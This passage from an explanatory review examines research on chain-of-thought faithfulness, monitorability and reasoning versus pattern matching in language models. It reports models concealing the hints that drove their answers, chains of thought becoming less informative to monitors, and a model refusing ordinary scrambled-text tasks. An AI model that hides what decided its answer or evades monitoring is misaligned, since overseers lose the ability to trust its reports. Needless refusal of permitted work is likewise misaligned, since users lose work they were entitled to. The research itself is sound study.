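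These results also suggest that the model was using its written reasoning, because otherwise a planted error would do little harm to its answers. Relying on written steps is therefore desirable only if the model also checks them.

### Images and misleading text

The conflict is easier to see in models that answer questions about pictures, because the picture determines the correct answer regardless of the text. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested five vision-language models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. The questions required simple skills such as counting objects and judging their positions.

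The researchers first replaced the reasoning with a short, empty thought. Across five models and five benchmarks, accuracy rose in 12 of the 25 comparisons, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. The largest fall was 2.25 points. On one set of multi-step questions, two models improved by more than 5 points when they skipped their reasoning. But in the results for four of the benchmarks, every model was less certain of its answer without the reasoning. The written reasoning mostly made these models more confident without making them more accurate.

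Misleading text had a much larger effect. Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers added a false caption to the question or began the chain with a false claim about the picture. Adding "but I think" after the false claim, or a disclaimer to the caption, recovered some of the loss. True captions raised accuracy and adding a disclaimer to them lowered it, so the models responded to captions and disclaimers whether or not the captions were true.

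Some models answered correctly even when their reasoning began with planted false text. In many of those cases, the chain still ended with the conclusion that the false claim was true, but the model gave the correct answer. The models that best resisted the planted text also contradicted their own chains most often, even on ordinary questions. They were harder to mislead partly because they relied less on their reasoning. Commercial models were much harder to mislead, gave answers more consistent with their chains, and often pointed out that the planted text was misleading.

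In their own training runs, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning while agreement between the chains and the answers fell. This matches what Kim and colleagues saw in chess. Training on misleading captions made the models more robust but did not stop this decline. Rewarding agreement did stop it, but combining the two methods made training unstable. The paper also acknowledges that agreement is a weaker property than faithfulness. If a model chose its answer first and then wrote a chain to fit it, the two would agree even though the chain had not produced the answer.

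### Hints that go unmentioned

A chain of thought can be consistent with the answer and still leave out what decided it. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so an accurate chain of thought should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

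Anthropic also found that training with an outcome reward at first raised the share of chains that mentioned the hint, but the share then leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. A separate experiment rewarded models for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose the hinted answer more than 99% of the time, but in five of six settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of chains. An outcome reward gives the same score whether or not the chain mentions the hint, so it does little to encourage models to mention it.

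These tests measure something different from causal importance. A model influenced by a hint might write a long argument for option A and rely on it when answering. Cutting the argument short would change the answer, so its causal importance would be high, but a reader still wouldn't learn why the model argued for A.

### Whether hard problems force the model to use its steps

Most of these experiments use problems that the model can solve without much writing, or questions where a hint supplies the answer. Harder problems may be different. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that even the strongest current models can't solve a complex problem without writing down intermediate results. On such problems, the model needs the chain to reach an answer, so the chain can't be just a justification added afterward.

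Experiments with hints provide some evidence that models rely on their written reasoning when a task requires real computation. In *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, Dhoot reports using eleven models to repeat an experiment by Emmons and colleagues. The models readily followed simple hints, including wrong ones, but when using a hint required real computation, they had to write that computation in the chain. This also fits Anthropic's finding that models disclosed hints less often on harder questions, because a hint that gives the answer makes a hard question easy.

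The reply is sound but has two limits. First, the model needs the written tokens as memory, but they may not mean what a reader thinks they mean. Second, which problems count as "hard" depends on what a model can do without writing, and that changes as models improve.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied the second of these and found that base models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to choosing among eight equally likely tokens, and better pre-training lowers it. Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by the LessWrong writer draganover, compiles further evidence that perplexity correlates strongly with unwritten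 reasoning. The post also mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can compute more before writing anything.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps in sequence. A model that can do three steps at a time without writing anything down has to record at least three intermediate results, while a model that can do six needs to record only one. The stronger model still depends on its written chain, but that chain may contain much less of the reasoning. On a five-step problem, the first model would still have to record an intermediate result, but the second could reach the answer whatever it wrote.

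These findings suggest that pre-training and architecture, rather than graded answers, are responsible for much of the change. OpenAI does link reinforcement learning to a different change, in which models can become better at controlling what their chains of thought contain. It expects the two trends together to make chains less informative as models become more capable, but describes both measures as imperfect proxies. For example, a model that can solve a problem without a chain of thought may still use the one it writes.

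## Reasoning or pattern matching on unfamiliar problems

A model that depends on its written steps might still produce them by imitating steps it has seen for similar problems. Critics call this statistical pattern matching and contrast it with reasoning, but the two can overlap. Every language model is statistical, because training fits its weights to examples and it picks each token by probability, but it can still use those weights to carry out a valid procedure. For example, one network trained on addition may learn to carry digits correctly for numbers it has never seen, while another gets the same training score by memorizing the sums. Telling them apart requires testing them on sums that weren't in the training examples.

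For this reason, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, make novelty part of their definition of logical reasoning, which they describe as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. A model that relies mainly on resemblance to its training examples should do worse in four situations:

1. Someone changes the names or numbers in a familiar problem, or adds an irrelevant detail.
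2. The problem is longer than those in training.
3. The problem combines familiar steps in a new way.
4. The test is new, so its questions can't have been in the training data.

A drop in accuracy does not prove that a model is pattern matching, because a sound reasoner can also make a mistake in a long calculation or misread a confusing question.

### New names, new numbers and irrelevant details

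Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. They tested 25 models, including OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
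|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by far the most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Eight worked examples of the same question without the irrelevant clause didn't help most of the models tested this way.

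Adding an irrelevant clause to the questions lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points and o1-preview's by 15, compared with their scores when only the names and numbers were changed. Training to reason may have helped o1-preview, although the two models could differ in other ways. A few of the questions are also ambiguous. One asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and o1-preview left the donated items out of its calculation. A student might do the same, assuming that an exam question would mention the donation only if it affected the answer.

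The evidence from new names and numbers is weaker. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the average score over the 50 new sets with the score on the original questions, which they treated as exact even though the original questions are just one more set. Gemma2-9B's scores on the new sets had a standard deviation of 3 points, and its original score was 2.6 standard deviations above their average. The gap was 1.8 standard deviations for o1-preview and almost zero for GPT-4o. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was on the high side of the new scores. This looks like a sign of memorization, but easier numbers in the original questions would also have raised every score, because all the models answered the same questions.

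*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reports that the original questions do have smaller numbers. The paper retested 20 of the open models with a method that allows for differences between questions, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. In four of those, the change was no longer significant after accounting for the size of the numbers. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the paper found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the drops they reported would not be significant under other statistical assumptions. The reanalysis did not test the effect of irrelevant clauses, so that result stands for the models of 2024.

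Red herrings mislead newer models much less often. *BrainBench* (2026) includes trick questions overloaded with red herrings, on which GPT-4o Mini scored 40% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 93%. Newer models still make mistakes on other trick questions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 73% on those with an unstated physical constraint.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, kept the mathematics of AIME problems unchanged and altered only the text. They used 13 alterations, such as reversing the letters of each word or writing the problem back and forth across a grid, and usually told the model how to undo them. Accuracy fell by an average of only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for the open model Nemotron-7B. (Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to work on scrambled text.)

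These losses don't show that the open models reason by surface resemblance. All the models did fairly well when the researchers swapped words for their opposites or inserted double negatives. The open models failed mostly on scrambled letters, which are hard for a language model to read because its tokens are usually whole words or large parts of words. A second experiment avoided this difficulty by putting several ordinary, unrelated problems in one prompt and grading only the last. Every open model, including one with 120 billion parameters, became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. The earlier reasoning evidently interfered with the later reasoning, which is a different weakness from matching familiar problems.

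### Longer problems

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, also at Apple, tested models on four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve jumping checkers and stacked blocks.

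The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On the easiest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium length, but every model scored zero on the longest ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, though they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help.

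The first objection was that the models ran out of output space. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens. The table combines that estimate with the chance that a model gets every move right if its accuracy on each move is 99% or 99.9%.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them | All correct at 99% per move | All correct at 99.9% per move |
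|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | under 0.01% | 2% |

A list of moves for eight disks fits easily within the limit of 64,000 tokens, so the limit can't explain the failures with eight disks. Lawsen argues that the models chose to stop early, and quotes one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move with eight disks typically came after about 40 moves, so the models were making mistakes, not just cutting their answers short.

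An accumulation of small errors is a better explanation, but not a complete one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 97% of the time with five disks. At the same error rate per move, it should have succeeded about three-quarters of the time with eight disks, but it almost always failed. Each move must have become harder as the number of disks grew, perhaps because the model had more to keep track of.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the current position. It still struggled at around eight disks. This rules out the length of a single answer as the cause of the difficulty, though the model still had to get all 255 moves right.

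The objection to River Crossing was more damaging. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the original experiment included such cases and counted them as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed them in a revised version and pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They suggest that the models had seen few examples of this puzzle on the web. But Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved it for 100 pairs when the boat held four, so length alone evidently did not make the model fail. With a boat that size, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, over and over. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, where few moves are safe.

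Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. This shows that the models could state the general procedure, but it is weak evidence of reasoning because the program is a standard textbook exercise. Knowing a procedure also does not guarantee carrying it out without a mistake. Even *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a very critical article in Communications of the ACM, concedes that many people make mistakes with eight disks.

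Later systems went far past this limit. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system built around language models that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The result shows that failure on long puzzles was not a permanent limit on what developers can build with these models. Much of the reliability came from MAKER's design, though, so the result doesn't show that a single chain of thought can be that long without errors.

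Reasoning also helps with deeply nested sentences such as the one in the title of *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025). On hard questions about sentences with six levels of complexity, thinking raised Claude's accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8% when the sentence described something plausible, and from 15.6% to 60.8% when it did not. A model that guessed from familiar associations should have done much worse on the implausible sentences. Even with thinking, Claude still got about 40% of the questions wrong for both kinds of sentence.

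### New combinations of familiar steps

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on strings of letters so that they could control exactly what was in the training data. The models learned two operations. One shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each task applied two operations in a row, and the training examples showed the intermediate result.

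The models were correct 100% of the time on familiar combinations. When they had trained on three of the four possible combinations and were tested on the fourth, they gave a fully correct response only 0.01% of the time. In one version of this test, they wrote the right steps and then the wrong answer. When they had learned the operations in only one order and were tested on the other, every chain was wrong but every answer was still correct, because APPLE becomes CCYRN in either order. A grader that checked only final answers would have given all those chains full marks.

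Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, which is too broad a claim for this experiment. Training a model on only three combinations of two operations does little to teach it the general rule that any operation can follow any other. In a follow-up test, the models quickly learned the new combination when it made up only 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues also prove that test error is at most the training error plus terms that include the difference between the training and test data. An upper limit can't show that a model must fail on different data, and if the two datasets have nothing in common, this limit is higher than the largest possible error.

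These models learned by imitation. Reinforcement learning might be better at teaching a model to combine skills, because the model tries approaches that no example contains. Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue that it is in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They report that reinforcement learning can teach a model to compute $f(g(x))$ if it can already compute $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ separately.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found similar progress on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems with more numbers than it had seen in training, and problems whose trees had unfamiliar shapes. It learned balanced expressions such as $(a+b)\times(c-d)$ before deeply nested ones, and stayed weak on expressions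 that nest to the right, such as $a-(b\times(c+d))$. This may be because the model writes from left to right, so it must commit to $a$ before working out the rest.

*OMEGA* (2025) reports much less transfer in mathematics. Training on separate skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but in almost all cases the model still failed on problems that required combining two skills. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that called for a new strategy.

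How well a model handles unfamiliar problems seems to depend on the problems it was trained on. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two mathematics problems so that the second requires the answer to the first. After training on these pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.39% on chains of three problems, compared with 40.27% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.38%, compared with 58.49%. The paper suggests that the method also works as a hidden process reward. A model that gets the first problem wrong will usually get the final answer wrong too, so grading the final answer indirectly checks an intermediate result.

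*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills involved, but training on the individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

The gains from reinforcement learning also depend on what the model learned beforehand. *Select and Improve* (2026) used problems that chain together several calculations in a finite field, a number system with a fixed number of elements. A model that had first imitated some two-part chains learned through reinforcement learning to solve chains of three to five parts. Reinforcement learning brought no improvement if the model had imitated only the separate calculations. The paper notes that this conflicts with the result from Yuan and colleagues.

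The results may conflict because the models differed in how often they succeeded by chance before training. If a model solves a combined problem in 5% of its attempts, 56% of groups of 16 will contain a success for GRPO to reinforce. At 0.1%, fewer than 2% of groups will. A model with broad pre-training has usually seen steps combined in many ways, so it probably succeeds more often at the start than one that has seen only separate skills. Gandhi and colleagues found a similar dependence on the starting model when they studied checking and backtracking. If this explanation is right, reinforcement learning can extend a way of combining steps well beyond the training examples, but it has trouble finding one that the model never produces.

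### Tests the model has already seen

Some evidence for pattern matching comes from training with random rewards. In a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarize, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore did not require accurate grading.

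*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that even rewards for wrong answers improved the Qwen model. Neither kind of reward helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct much, and both eventually made it worse. The paper attributes much of the difference to contamination, the presence of test problems in Qwen's pre-training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text exactly for 54.60% of them, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

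Some of the gain came from a low starting point, because the official chat template lowers the Qwen base models' scores before training, as Liu and colleagues also found.

Contamination explains why the model had stored answers, but not how random rewards could help it recover them. Random rewards don't depend on the content of a response, so their effects should cancel out over many groups. Shao and colleagues think the limit GRPO places on each update prevents this and favors habits the model already has. One such habit in Qwen was reasoning in computer code. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes instead that such training switches the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

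*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It argues that the limit on updates has too small an effect to act as a learning signal, and that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's responses are. Models other than Qwen also improved in its experiments. The paper rejects contamination as an explanation because its training datasets are not among Qwen's listed sources, but the web pages used for pre-training could still have included copies of the MATH-500 test problems.

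*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) suggests that memorized answers are not the whole explanation. Researchers trained OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on prompts of random tokens, with or without an instruction to solve the math problem. The outcomes with and without the instruction differed sharply, even though neither prompt contained a problem. The paper's explanation is that an instruction can bring out useful behavior, which random updates sometimes strengthen. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

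This affects much of the research on small models, because many experiments use Qwen2.5 and older mathematics tests. A gain of 10 or 20 points on MATH-500 is not good evidence of better reasoning unless the researchers also tried random rewards or used a newer test. In Shao and colleagues' study, the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

Shojaee and colleagues found a similar sign of contamination in larger models, which did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 AIME, although people did better on the 2025 test. However, reasoning models outperformed their ordinary counterparts by more on the 2025 test than on the 2024 test. If that advantage came mainly from remembered answers, it should have been smaller on the 2025 test.

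### Problems nobody had solved

An open problem is the strictest test of this kind because no solution exists for a model to have memorized. Quanta Magazine mentions one that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026, and much larger results followed that fall.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof is therefore valid reasoning on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years.

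In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (November 2026).

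Some of these problems were well known. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. The previous record for a whole year was four. Counterexamples, which a model might find by trying many cases, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

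It is no longer plausible that these systems can only repeat solutions they have seen. They may work by recombining known techniques, as mathematicians do, but a new combination that proves an open conjecture is reasoning by any useful definition. The results do not show how reliable a typical chain of thought is. The model made no reported progress on about 90% of the 4,000 problems, and a proof checker can make even an unreliable model productive. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct, a system that checks 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of finding a proof, even though nearly all its reasoning is wrong.

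The results also don't show how much graded-answer training contributed. The models had far more pre-training than the small ones in controlled experiments, and may have used much more computation on each problem. The amount of human help also varied. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). OpenAI's single prompts left less room for guidance, but people still chose the problems. To isolate the effect of the training, a developer would have to test a model on the same open problems before and after reinforcement learning, with the same prompts, computing budget and proof checker.
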